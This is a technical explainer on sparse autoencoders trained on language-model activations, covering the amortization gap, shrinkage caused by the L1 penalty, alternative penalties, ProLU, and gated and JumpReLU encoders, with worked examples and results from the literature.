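# Encoder shrinkage and the amortization gap in sparse autoencoders

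## How a sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a code

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. The larger network computes a list of numbers, called the activation vector, at each layer for each position in its input. The SAE approximates this vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognizable thing, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge, so that the sum shows what the network was representing at that point.

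SAEs have had mixed results so far. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting and steering concepts that the experimenters had named in advance. It argues that SAEs are still good at discovering concepts that nobody had thought to name. It attributes the failures partly to the SAE's reconstruction containing less information about the input than the original activation does. Some of that information is lost because the dictionary doesn't contain it, and some because the encoder, the part of the SAE that assigns a value to each dictionary entry, misses information that the dictionary does contain.

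### Superposition and the sparse model

A network's neurons, the individual numbers in its activation vector, are poor units for interpreting it because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies this effect in a toy model. According to Bricken and colleagues' summary of the result, superposition can arise in ordinary training if the useful features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs.

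A space of M dimensions has room for only M mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially more if the directions may overlap a little. An active feature then distorts the readings of features whose directions overlap with its own. Sparsity matters because these distortions add up when many features are active at once. In this picture, features also combine by addition. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a vision model, where the representation of an elephant plus that of a pink ball is close to the representation of an image that shows both.

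Write the feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix D, and the model is

x ≈ Df

Here x is the activation vector, D is the dictionary, and each column of D is an atom of length 1. The code f has one entry per atom, which gives the strength of that feature in x. The entries are zero or positive, and nearly all are zero. The set of non-zero entries is called the code's support. D has more columns than rows, so there are more unknowns than equations. Infinitely many codes therefore fit the same x, and only the requirement that the code be sparse can single one out.

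### Encoder, decoder and loss

The standard SAE computes the code and the reconstruction x̂ in a single pass:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Each row of W belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE's hidden layer paired with one atom. The row's inner product with x, plus the latent's bias from b, is the pre-activation. ReLU keeps positive pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent by its atom and adds everything up. Its bias c is a constant offset, which drops out of the algebra if one measures x from that offset. (Bricken and colleagues subtract it from x before applying W, which amounts to a different choice of b.)

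Training adjusts W, b, c and D together to make the following quantity small on average over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The squared distance is the reconstruction term. The sparsity term is the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' absolute values, and λ sets how much reconstruction error training trades for a smaller sum. The atoms need a fixed length because otherwise training could double every atom and halve every latent, which would leave x̂ unchanged and halve the penalty without making the code sparser. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues normalize their atoms for this reason in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

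L0 counts the non-zero entries of a code. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) trained an SAE with 16,896 latents on 768-dimensional activations from the language model GPT-2 Small. The SAE's codes had a mean L0 of 35.66, so about 0.2% of the latents were active on average per token.

The other measure, loss recovered, tests whether the rest of the language model can still work with the reconstruction. Researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and record its next-token prediction loss, L_SAE. They compare this with the loss of the untouched model, L_orig, and with the loss after overwriting x with zeros (or with its mean), L_zero:

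loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_orig)

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0. Replacing a layer's activations with zeros raises the loss to 8.0, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3.5. The SAE then recovers 90% of the loss (4.5 out of 5.0). This percentage makes the SAE look better than it is, because zeroing a whole layer damages the model so much that the denominator is large. The remaining 10% is a 0.5 increase in loss, which is a serious deterioration for a language model.

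### The problem behind the encoder

Suppose D is fixed and someone asks for the best code for one particular x. Bricken and colleagues call this the inner problem of dictionary learning. In its usual form it reads:

minimize ½‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁ over all codes f ≥ 0

Solving for the code separately for each x is called per-sample inference. Iterative algorithms such as ISTA and its faster version FISTA start from a code of zeros, take a small step that reduces the reconstruction error, shrink every entry toward zero, and repeat until the code stops changing. An SAE's encoder is a single function that computes a code for any input without iterating, and its output is used in place of the solution. This is called amortized inference because the encoder is trained once, and each new input then needs only a forward pass.

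The ½ conveniently cancels a 2 in the derivative, but not every paper includes it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) includes it, while O'Neill and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues leave it out. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) uses both forms. Leaving out the ½ doubles the reconstruction term, which halves the relative effect of λ, so λ = 0.1 without the ½ is equivalent to λ = 0.05 with it.

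Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced sparse coding in 1996 as an account of how the visual cortex might represent natural images. They learned the dictionary and solved for a code for each image. Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to word embeddings in 2015, and Klindt and colleagues report that people's accuracy at spotting the odd word out, a test of whether a dimension has a clear meaning, rose from 57% to 71%. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun had already sped up inference in 2010 with LISTA, a network whose layers are ISTA steps with learned weights. LISTA takes the dictionary as given, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary and encoder together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that only the training loss ties the SAE's encoder to the sparse-coding problem. Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs to language models in 2023, as did Bricken and colleagues, and both groups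 found latents that were much easier to interpret than neurons.

Bricken and colleagues chose the one-pass encoder after trying several classical methods, for two reasons. It scales easily to very large datasets (they trained on 8 billion activations), and they worried that iterative methods might be too strong, recovering features from the activations that the language model itself cannot use. Exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, and a transformer layer is certainly not solving it, whereas an SAE encoder has about the same computing power as such a layer. O'Neill and colleagues find this limit on the encoder too restrictive, because activations are the product of many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. If Bricken and colleagues are right to worry, some of what an encoder misses was never available to the model either. Those misses would matter less for an account of what the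 model does, but the encoder's code would still be a poor solution to the problem above.

### An example with three atoms

A case in the plane is small enough to check by hand. O'Neill and colleagues and Barin-Pacela and colleagues both illustrate their arguments with three features in two dimensions, and the same setting works here. Take three unit atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.866), d3 = (−0.5, −0.866)

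Any two of them have an inner product of −0.5. Let the activation contain one strong feature and one weak one:

x = 1·d1 + 0.4·d2 = (0.8, 0.346)

The correct code is (1, 0.4, 0), which reconstructs x exactly. Other codes do too, because the three atoms sum to zero and adding the same amount to all three latents leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For example, (1.5, 0.9, 0.5) fits just as well. Among the non-negative codes that fit, (1, 0.4, 0) has both the fewest non-zero entries and the smallest L1 norm. If negative entries were allowed, (0.6, 0, −0.4) would also fit exactly and have a smaller L1 norm (1.0 against 1.4), but it would incorrectly activate the third latent instead of the second.

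Now give the SAE an encoder whose rows equal the atoms, with all biases at zero. Cunningham and colleagues tie their encoder to their dictionary in this way, expecting that the direction that detects a feature should be about the same as the direction that defines it. The pre-activations are the inner products of x with the atoms:

- latent 1: 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.8
- latent 2: 0.4 + 1 × (−0.5) = −0.1
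- latent 3: −0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.7

After ReLU the code is (0.8, 0, 0). The encoder understates the strong feature by a fifth and misses the weak one, because the overlap with d1 subtracts 0.5 from a value that should have been 0.4. The reconstruction is (0.8, 0), and its squared error is 0.12, about 16% of the squared length of x, even though the dictionary can express x perfectly. This calculation includes no sparsity penalty, so the underestimation here is separate from the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

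### The amortization gap

The amortization gap puts a number on this failure. Write Q(f) for the quantity to minimize, ½‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁. With the dictionary held fixed, the gap for one input is

gap(x) = Q(encoder's code) − min Q(f) over all f ≥ 0

Mencattini and colleagues define the gap this way, apart from the ½ and the sign restriction, and average it over a dataset. They minimize over codes with positive or negative entries, but a ReLU encoder cannot return negative entries, so the fair comparison is with the best non-negative code. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every input.

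In the example with λ = 0.05, the encoder's code has a loss of ½ × 0.12 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.10, and the correct code has a loss of 0 + 0.05 × 1.4 = 0.07. The minimum loss is slightly lower, 0.065, at the code (0.9, 0.3, 0), because the penalty pushes the optimal values a little below the true ones. The gap is therefore 0.035, about a third of the encoder's loss. If we cap L0 at 2 instead of using a penalty, we compare only squared errors, which are 0.12 for the encoder's code and 0 for the best code.

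An encoder's code can fall short of the best one in its magnitudes or in its support, and the two errors need different remedies. If the encoder had returned (0.8, 0.1, 0), the right latents would be active with the wrong values, and a least-squares fit on those two atoms would restore (1, 0.4, 0). Refitting the code (0.8, 0, 0) changes nothing, because 0.8 is already the best coefficient for d1 alone. The strong feature's value can be corrected only once the weak feature is in the support. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures both errors on a trained SAE. In one configuration, the encoder's supports overlapped by roughly 82% with those of a single-shot form of orthogonal matching pursuit, which scores the atoms once, keeps the highest-scoring ones and then fits their coefficients by least squares. The least-squares refit lowered the relative reconstruction error by 0.024.

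Better inference does not fix a wrong dictionary. Suppose training had placed the second atom at 90 degrees instead of 120. The best code for x would then be close to (0.8, 0.346, 0), which reconstructs x perfectly and has a smaller L1 norm than the correct code. The mistake can't be detected from this input, but it shows up on others. An input made of the true second feature alone now needs two latents, with values of about 1.73 and 1, while the correct dictionary would need only one, with a value of 1. An encoder that returned the best code for every input would have an amortization gap of zero on this dictionary, but its codes would still misdescribe the network.

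The literature uses "amortization gap" more loosely than the strict definition allows. O'Neill and colleagues, who brought the term to SAEs, define it as the difference between the encoder's codes and optimal sparse codes, without stating that both must use the same dictionary. Their experiments include both shared dictionaries and dictionaries learned separately by each method. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report an amortization gap between SAEs and a sparse-coding method that trains its own dictionary, so their figure combines encoder error with dictionary error. When they then run FISTA on the SAE's dictionary, most of the difference remains, so most of it was not an amortization gap in the strict sense. Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, go further and blame the shared encoder for faults that arise during training, including dead latents,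 which never activate, and feature splitting, where several latents divide one feature between them. A large reported "amortization gap" is therefore evidence against the encoder only if both methods used the same dictionary.

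## How the L1 penalty shrinks feature activations

The L1 penalty grows with the value of every latent, so it switches off latents that should be inactive but also lowers the values of those that should be active. Researchers call this systematic underestimation shrinkage, or feature suppression. Even an encoder that minimized the training loss perfectly would show it, because the penalty moves the minimum away from the true latent values.

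### One atom

Take a single unit atom d and an activation x = g·d, so that the true value of the latent is g. If the SAE reports the value f, the loss is

½(g − f)² + λf

The derivative with respect to f is f − g + λ, which is zero at

f = g − λ

If the true activation g is smaller than the penalty coefficient λ, the derivative of the loss is positive for every activation f above zero, so the best value of f is zero. If g is larger than λ, the slope of the reconstruction term gets shallower as f rises toward g, while the slope of the penalty stays at λ. The two slopes cancel at f = g − λ, so the best activation is λ below the true one.

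Without the ½ in front of the squared error, the shortfall is λ/2. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) uses this form and gives an example in which λ and the feature's strength are both 1, so the SAE reconstructs 1/2. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) also divides the squared error by the dimension of the activation. This makes the shortfall λ × dimension / 2, so even a small λ can cause a large shortfall when the dimension is high. The paper used 512-dimensional activations and a λ of 0.002, so by this formula each active latent should be 0.512 too low.

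The L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from every active latent, so weak activations lose a larger share of their value. With λ = 0.1 and a factor of ½ on the squared error, a feature of strength 1 shrinks to 0.9, a loss of 10%. A feature of strength 0.4 shrinks to 0.3, a loss of 25%, and one of strength 0.05 shrinks to zero. In this simple case, the shrinkage doesn't depend on how often the feature occurs. If the feature is present in a fraction p of inputs, p multiplies both the squared error and the penalty in the average loss, so it cancels.

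A ReLU encoder can compute this optimum exactly, with d as its row and −λ as its bias. The bias sets a threshold, which is useful because it sets to zero any latents that respond only to slight interference from other features. But it also subtracts λ from every latent that passes the threshold, which distorts the values of features that are present.

### Overlapping atoms

When several atoms are active, the amount of shrinkage depends on the angles between them. At the optimum, the residual x − Df has an inner product of λ with every active atom, because the gradients of the reconstruction term and the penalty must cancel for each active latent.

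In the three-atom example, x = 1·d1 + 0.4·d2, and the two atoms have an inner product of −0.5. Let s1 and s2 be the amounts by which the two latents fall short. The residual is then s1·d1 + s2·d2, and the condition becomes

s1 − 0.5·s2 = λ

−0.5·s1 + s2 = λ

The solution is s1 = s2 = 2λ, so the best code is (1 − 2λ, 0.4 − 2λ, 0). The third latent stays at zero because the residual points directly away from its atom. With λ = 0.1 the code is (0.8, 0.2, 0), so the strong feature loses a fifth of its value and the weak feature loses half. With λ = 0.2 the weak feature drops to zero and the code is (0.6, 0, 0).

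The encoder with zero biases in the previous section also output 0.8 for the strong feature, so a latent's value alone isn't enough to tell whether the penalty or the encoder lowered it.

The shortfall here is twice that of a single atom because the two atoms point partly in opposite directions. Their reconstruction errors partly cancel, so both latents shrink further before the reconstruction term balances the L1 penalty. Perpendicular atoms would each lose λ, and atoms with an inner product of +0.5 would each lose only two thirds of λ.

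The L1 penalty lowers the sum of the latents, but in a dictionary with many overlapping atoms it can push an individual latent above its true value. Suppose one active atom has an inner product of 0.6 with each of two others, which are perpendicular to each other. Under the penalty, the first atom's optimal latent value is about 0.7λ above the truth, while the other two are about 1.4λ below it.

### The same effect in regression

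Statisticians know this effect from the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996 as a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The name stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". Selection means the penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and shrinkage means it reduces the rest. Finding a sparse code for a fixed dictionary is a lasso problem with the atoms as predictors and the latents as coefficients.

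Wright and Sharkey point to a remedy from that literature, which Belloni and Chernozhukov described in 2009: using the lasso to choose the predictors, then refitting their coefficients without the penalty. In the three-atom example, this restores the true code at λ = 0.1 but not at λ = 0.2, because the lasso has already set the weak latent to zero.

### Measuring shrinkage in a trained SAE

Nobody knows the true feature values inside a language model, so it isn't possible to subtract a trained SAE's latents from the right answers. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead ask how far the reconstructions are from the best overall scale. They define the relative reconstruction bias γ as the number for which x̂/γ is closest to x in mean squared error. Solving for it gives

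γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂ · x]

where E is the average over many activations. An SAE with γ = 1 has no bias of this kind. A γ of 0.8 means that multiplying every reconstruction by 1/0.8 = 1.25 would reduce the error as much as any single factor can.

At λ = 0.1, the example's code gives the reconstruction (0.7, 0.173), and γ is 0.52/0.62, or about 0.84. Multiplying the code by 1/γ gives roughly (0.95, 0.24, 0) and cuts the squared error from 0.04 to 0.02. The strong latent is now nearly right, but the weak one is still far below 0.4 because the penalty halved it and reduced the strong one by only a fifth.

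In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' experiments, standard SAEs had γ below 1 at most sites, and a stronger penalty usually lowered it further. Their gated SAEs, which penalize the decision to activate a latent but not its reported value, stayed close to 1. The two kinds of SAE use differently scaled λ, so the fair comparison is between SAEs with about the same L0:

| Model and site | Standard SAE: L0 | γ | Gated SAE: L0 | γ |
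|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, residual stream, layer 20 | 10.4 | 0.773 | 10.0 | 1.003 |
| Gemma-7B, residual stream, layer 20 | 27.8 | 0.879 | 28.0 | 0.997 |
| Gemma-7B, MLP output, layer 20 | 31.4 | 0.877 | 32.7 | 1.004 |
| Gemma-7B, attention output, layer 20 | 25.1 | 0.786 | 22.8 | 1.009 |
| Pythia-2.8B, attention output, layer 4 | 24.2 | 0.848 | 24.7 | 1.007 |
| Pythia-2.8B, residual stream, layer 4 | 15.9 | 0.966 | 16.2 | 1.001 |

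The residual stream is the running sum to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, and an MLP is a layer's feed-forward part. Shrinkage is severe at some sites and slight at others. A few SAEs had a γ well above 1, including a standard SAE on layer 20 of Gemma-7B, at 2.18. Only 9% of that SAE's latents ever activated, so its high γ looks more like the result of a failed training run than the opposite of shrinkage.

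In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) measured γ on two small transformers, one trained on lists of chess moves and the other on lists of Othello moves. γ was about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello, and they suggest that the models or the data may account for the difference. Gated SAEs were less biased than standard ones in both games.

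Their standard loss uses the plain distance ‖x − x̂‖ instead of its square, so the constant subtraction doesn't apply. With a plain distance, the pull toward the true value doesn't weaken as the error shrinks. If λ is below 1 and the SAE reconstructs everything else perfectly, a single feature keeps its full value. If an error of length r remains in other directions, the feature loses λr/√(1 − λ²), so shrinkage grows in proportion to r.

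γ can be 1 even when the code is wrong. The zero-bias encoder, whose code was wrong, reconstructs the example as (0.8, 0), so ‖x̂‖² and x̂ · x are both 0.64 and γ is exactly 1. No rescaling of that reconstruction would bring it closer to x. γ can therefore reveal a scale problem in an SAE, but not errors in the support or any understatement that goes with them.

### Repairing a trained SAE

Wright and Sharkey aimed to remove shrinkage after training. They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on the residual stream of each layer of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and measured the ratio of each reconstruction's length to that of the original activation. The ratio averaged between 0.84 and 0.89 in five of the six layers and 0.995 in the last.

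This ratio exaggerates shrinkage, for a reason Rajamanoharan and colleagues give when discussing γ. Even with γ = 1, an SAE that reconstructs its inputs imperfectly must produce reconstructions shorter on average than the inputs, because the part it misses has some length. In the example, the reconstruction (0.8, 0) has γ = 1 but is only 92% as long as x.

The repair adds one scaling factor per latent between the encoder and the decoder, then trains a few of the SAE's parameters without the sparsity penalty. Whenever Wright and Sharkey let any part of the encoder train, even only its biases, many more latents became active and the codes were no longer sparse. They therefore froze the encoder, which kept the same latents active in every code.

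Training the scaling factors alone reduced the mean squared error by 6.0% on average. It also closed 15.6% of the perplexity gap between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next token. Training the decoder's atoms and bias as well raised these figures to 8.8% and 24.1%. Continuing to train the original SAE for the same number of tokens gained only 0.2% and 0.5%, so the improvement didn't come from extra training. In layer 3, for example, training the scaling factors, atoms and bias together lowered perplexity from 85.3 to 75.2 and raised the length ratio from 0.84 to 0.93, while L0 stayed at 45.5.

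These gains are modest, since three quarters of the perplexity gap remained. One limit is that a constant scaling factor can't undo a subtraction. If the penalty subtracts 0.1 from a feature whose strength is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0.2, the latent's activations are 0.9 and 0.1. Correcting the first requires a factor of 1.11 and correcting the second requires a factor of 2, so no single factor corrects both.

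The learned factors in layer 5 only partly matched the theory, which predicts that weak features need larger factors and that frequency is irrelevant. As predicted, a latent's factor was negatively correlated with the logarithm of its activation strength (−0.71). But it also had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of how often the latent was active, and controlling for strength reduced this only to 0.65. Wright and Sharkey conclude that the penalty mostly suppresses features that activate often but weakly.

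They had expected rare features to have a different problem, regression dilution, in which noise in an input lowers its regression coefficient. A rare feature's latent responds more often to interference than to the feature itself, so its encoder row is noisier. Repairing the decoder can't fix this because the fault is in the encoder. Regression dilution also doesn't explain why frequent features needed larger factors. Overlap between atoms that are often active together is a possible cause, because it changes how much each latent loses, but the experiment doesn't test this.

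### Directions learned under the penalty

Rescaling the latents assumes that the SAE has learned the right directions and that only the sizes of the activations are wrong. But the L1 penalty acts throughout training and can affect the directions too. In the previous section's faulty dictionary, the second atom is at 90 degrees instead of 120. The latents for x add up to 1.15 with this dictionary and 1.4 with the correct one, so the penalty favours the wrong atom on inputs like x. Rescaling the latents can't correct this error because it doesn't change the atom's direction.

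Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how far rescaling can repair the damage. They trained a standard SAE on GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, and froze it. They then learned a scale and a shift for each latent's value, without changing which latents were active. The shift allows the correction to undo a constant subtraction. The correction removed the shrinkage but improved loss recovered only a little, and a gated SAE with the same number of latents still did much better at equal L0. They infer that the gated SAE had learned better encoder and decoder directions.

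The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Correcting the magnitudes is clearly not enough, but part of the remaining gap could be due to badly placed thresholds. The frozen SAE kept its old thresholds as well as its old directions, and standard SAEs tend to have many latents that are active at very low values. These latents raise L0 and contribute little to the reconstruction. An L1 penalty does little to suppress them because it is proportional to their activations, which are small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that simple pruning of these latents could close some of the gap.

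They also compared the dictionaries directly using inference-time optimization (ITO), which infers codes for each sample from a trained SAE's decoder. They used gradient pursuit, a greedy search algorithm that adds atoms one by one and adjusts the coefficients as it goes. With ITO, the best gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best standard one. The gap between an SAE's own codes and the ITO codes was much smaller for gated SAEs, and correcting the standard SAE's scale and shift didn't account for the difference. Much of the gated SAE's advantage therefore seems to come from its encoder.

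The best standard dictionary came from an SAE with a weak penalty, whose own codes had an L0 of about 100. Even when ITO could use only 10 atoms per input, dictionaries from SAEs with an L0 near 100 did better than those from SAEs trained to an L0 of about 10, as one would expect if a strong L1 penalty harms the atoms themselves. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that L0 is sensitive to noise and that the many barely active latents in standard SAEs inflate it, so the comparison may overstate how densely the better dictionaries were trained.

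### Penalties that spare strong latents

If the trouble comes from a penalty that pulls equally hard at every value, one can use a penalty that pulls less on large values. Three alternatives to λf for each latent are:

- **Square root**, λ√f. Its slope is λ/(2√f), which is 5λ at f = 0.01, half of λ at f = 1 and a quarter of λ at f = 4.
- **Tanh**, λ·tanh(f). Its slope is close to λ for small f, 0.42λ at f = 1 and 0.01λ at f = 3. What counts as large depends on the scale of the activations.
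- **Lp**, λfᵖ with p below 1. Its slope is λp·fᵖ⁻¹, and as p approaches zero the penalty approaches a fixed charge for each active latent, which is L0. The square root is the case p = 0.5.

The table gives the activation that minimizes the loss for a single feature under each penalty. The loss includes the factor of ½, and λ is chosen separately for each penalty so that all four set features weaker than 0.1 to zero.

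| True value | L1 | Tanh | Square root | Lp, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just above 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

With the square root and Lp penalties, a feature that stays nonzero keeps most of its value, but the training problem is no longer convex in the code. The slope of both penalties becomes infinite as f approaches zero, so zero is a local minimum even for a strong feature, and gradient descent can get stuck there.

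Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, tried the square root penalty on layer 3 of Pythia-70m and report lower reconstruction error with fewer active latents. They also removed the weakest activations, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone. Adam Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the tanh penalty in February 2024. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite that work when they caution that L0 and loss recovered don't fully measure an SAE's quality.

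Karvonen and colleagues deal with the local minima by changing p during training, a method they call p-annealing. They use the ordinary L1 penalty (p = 1) for the first 10,000 steps, so that the SAE first gets near a good solution, and then lower p steadily to 0.2. In early experiments, training with a low p from the start tended to get stuck. Changing p also changes the size of the penalty, so they adjust λ at each step to keep the total penalty on recent batches the same:

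new λ = old λ × (sum of fᵖ with the old p) / (sum of fᵖ with the new p)

On the chess and Othello models, p-annealing reduced the bias in γ about as much as gating did. Board games have well-defined facts about each position, such as whether there is a knight on f3, so Karvonen and colleagues could also check the latents against these facts. For each fact, they took the score of the latent that predicted it best, then averaged these scores to get a measure they call coverage. SAEs with p-annealing consistently had better coverage than standard SAEs and about the same as gated ones, though in some comparisons the gated SAEs recovered more of the model's loss. Since p-annealing leaves the encoder's architecture unchanged, changing the penalty alone can achieve much of what gating does, at least on these small models.

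### ProLU

The encoder's bias is another place to intervene. A ReLU latent with a negative bias subtracts a constant from its input, and larger encoder weights can make up for this at only one strength. With a bias of −0.1 and weights 10% larger, the latent is exact for a feature of strength 1, but reads 0.34 for a strength of 0.4 and 3.2 for a strength of 3. Taggart (2024), in *ProLU*, proposes an activation function that uses the bias only as a threshold. Let m be the encoder's linear output before the bias b is added:

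ProLU(m, b) = m if m > 0 and m + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

With b = −0.1, an input of 0.4 gives 0.4 and an input of 0.08 gives 0. *Zero-Bias Autoencoders and the Benefits of Co-adapting Features* introduced a similar function, TRec, a decade earlier. ProLU differs in that each latent has its own threshold, which is learned during training.

Learning b is difficult because a small change in it almost never changes the output, except when an input crosses the threshold and the output jumps. The true gradient for b is therefore zero almost everywhere, so training needs an artificial one. Taggart tried two versions. The simpler one follows ReLU and uses a gradient of 1 for both m and b whenever the latent is active. The other uses a straight-through estimator, which replaces the missing derivative of a step function with a substitute, and gives gradients of 1 + m for m and m for b. This gives more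 weight in training to strong activations, which shrinkage distorts least relative to their size.

Taggart ran three sets of experiments, 108 runs in all, on layer 6 of GPT-2, with about 400 million tokens of training data. ProLU gave a better trade-off between L0 and the language model's loss than ReLU did with either an L1 or a square-root penalty. Below an L0 of 25, the best SAEs combined ProLU with an L1 penalty. The square-root penalty did best above 25, but no SAEs with ProLU and an L1 penalty fell in that range.

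It isn't clear that the better response curve is responsible for ProLU's results. Taggart predicted that ProLU would do no better than ReLU at what training optimizes, a low squared error at a given L1 norm, and the results largely bore this out. He suggests that the artificial gradients may happen to point toward a lower L0, which researchers want but can't optimize directly. When he applied the straight-through gradient to b alone and kept the true gradient for m, performance was significantly worse, and he had no satisfying explanation. A comparison of L1 with L0 suggested that ProLU's latents were suppressed less, but the L1 penalty still pushes every active latent to be smaller than it should be, even with the subtraction gone from the activation function.

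## Gated and JumpReLU encoders: separating detection from magnitude

An SAE's encoder determines which latents are active and estimates the strength of each active one. The L1 penalty helps select the active latents but distorts the strength estimates, even with ProLU. Gated SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs do not penalize these estimates.

### Soft and hard thresholds

A ReLU with a negative bias acts as a soft threshold: it sets small inputs to zero and subtracts the threshold from the rest. A hard threshold sets the same inputs to zero and leaves the others alone. JumpReLU, the activation function in this section, is a hard threshold. With both thresholds at 0.5, the outputs are:

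| Pre-activation | Shifted ReLU | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

Both functions detect the same features, but the shifted ReLU outputs a sixth of the weaker feature's magnitude and three quarters of the stronger feature's.

The threshold has to be above zero because other features interfere. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical feature that is present in half of all inputs. When the feature is absent, interference makes its pre-activation vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the pre-activation varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a threshold of 0, the latent is active on half of the inputs that lack the feature. A threshold of 1 cuts this to 16% and still catches 98% of the inputs that have the feature. But a ReLU with this threshold subtracts 1 from every pre-activation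 above it. Doubling the output restores a pre-activation of 2 but turns 1.5 into 1 and 2.5 into 3, whereas JumpReLU leaves all three values unchanged.

Real features are much rarer than this one. If the feature were present in only 1% of inputs, a threshold of 1 would produce about 16 false activations for every correct one. The threshold would have to be higher, so the ReLU would distort the values more. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer the example to build intuition and haven't tested it on a real model.

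### The gated encoder

A gated SAE computes two numbers for each latent. The gate decides whether the latent is active, and the magnitude path computes the value it will have if it is. With x measured from the decoder's bias, the encoder is:

u = W_gate x + b_gate

m = ReLU(W_mag x + b_mag)

f = m where u > 0, and 0 elsewhere

Separate encoder weight matrices for the two paths would make the SAE 50% larger. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this by setting each row of W_mag to the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number, eʳ. Both paths then use the same direction for each feature and differ only in scale and bias. This design adds only two parameters per latent to a standard SAE.

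The training loss has three terms:

‖x − Df‖² + λ‖ReLU(u)‖₁ + ‖x − D_frozen ReLU(u)‖²

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error. It trains the decoder and the magnitude path, but it can't train the gate's decisions, because the gate is a step function and a small change in u almost never changes its output.

The second term makes the gate sparse by applying the L1 penalty to the positive part of u, which has a useful gradient, unlike the gate's output of 0 or 1. By itself, this term would push every u down until no latent was ever active.

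The third term prevents that by requiring the positive parts of u to reconstruct x through the decoder. The gate therefore learns to detect features much as a standard SAE's encoder does. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its gradient changes the gate but not the atoms. Otherwise the atoms would have to suit the gate's shrunken values as well as the correct ones.

For a single unit atom with a feature of strength g and a gate value u, the second and third terms add up to (g − u)² + λu, which is smallest at u = g − λ/2. With λ = 1, a gate with a bias of −0.5 gives u = −0.2, 0.1 and 1.5 for features of strength 0.3, 0.6 and 2, so it turns the first off and keeps the other two active. The magnitude path has no penalty, so it can output 0.6 and 2 for those two. The gate still shrinks its own values, but the SAE uses only their signs.

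The L1 penalty therefore still sets the threshold for detecting a feature. In this example, the SAE misses any feature weaker than λ/2, just as a standard SAE would. With tied weights, the penalty can also affect the directions the magnitude path uses, because the two paths share them.

The tied encoder is equivalent to a single linear layer followed by a JumpReLU. For one latent, let w be its row of W_gate. The gate is open when

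w·x + b_gate > 0

Multiplying by eʳ and adding b_mag to both sides gives

eʳ w·x + b_mag > b_mag − eʳ b_gate

The left side is the magnitude path's pre-activation z, and the right side is a constant, θ. The latent's value is z if z is above θ and zero otherwise, which is a JumpReLU with threshold θ. If θ is negative, the magnitude path's ReLU still sets negative z to zero, so the effective threshold is zero. In the single-atom example, b_gate is −0.5 and r and b_mag are zero, so θ is 0.5.

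### How gated SAEs perform

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested gated SAEs on the MLP neurons of GELU-1L, on five layers of Pythia-2.8B and on four layers of Gemma-7B. In the two larger models, they trained SAEs on the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream. A gated SAE runs its decoder twice in each training step, which takes up to 50% more computation. To compensate, they gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents, usually 196,608 compared with 131,072 for the gated SAEs.

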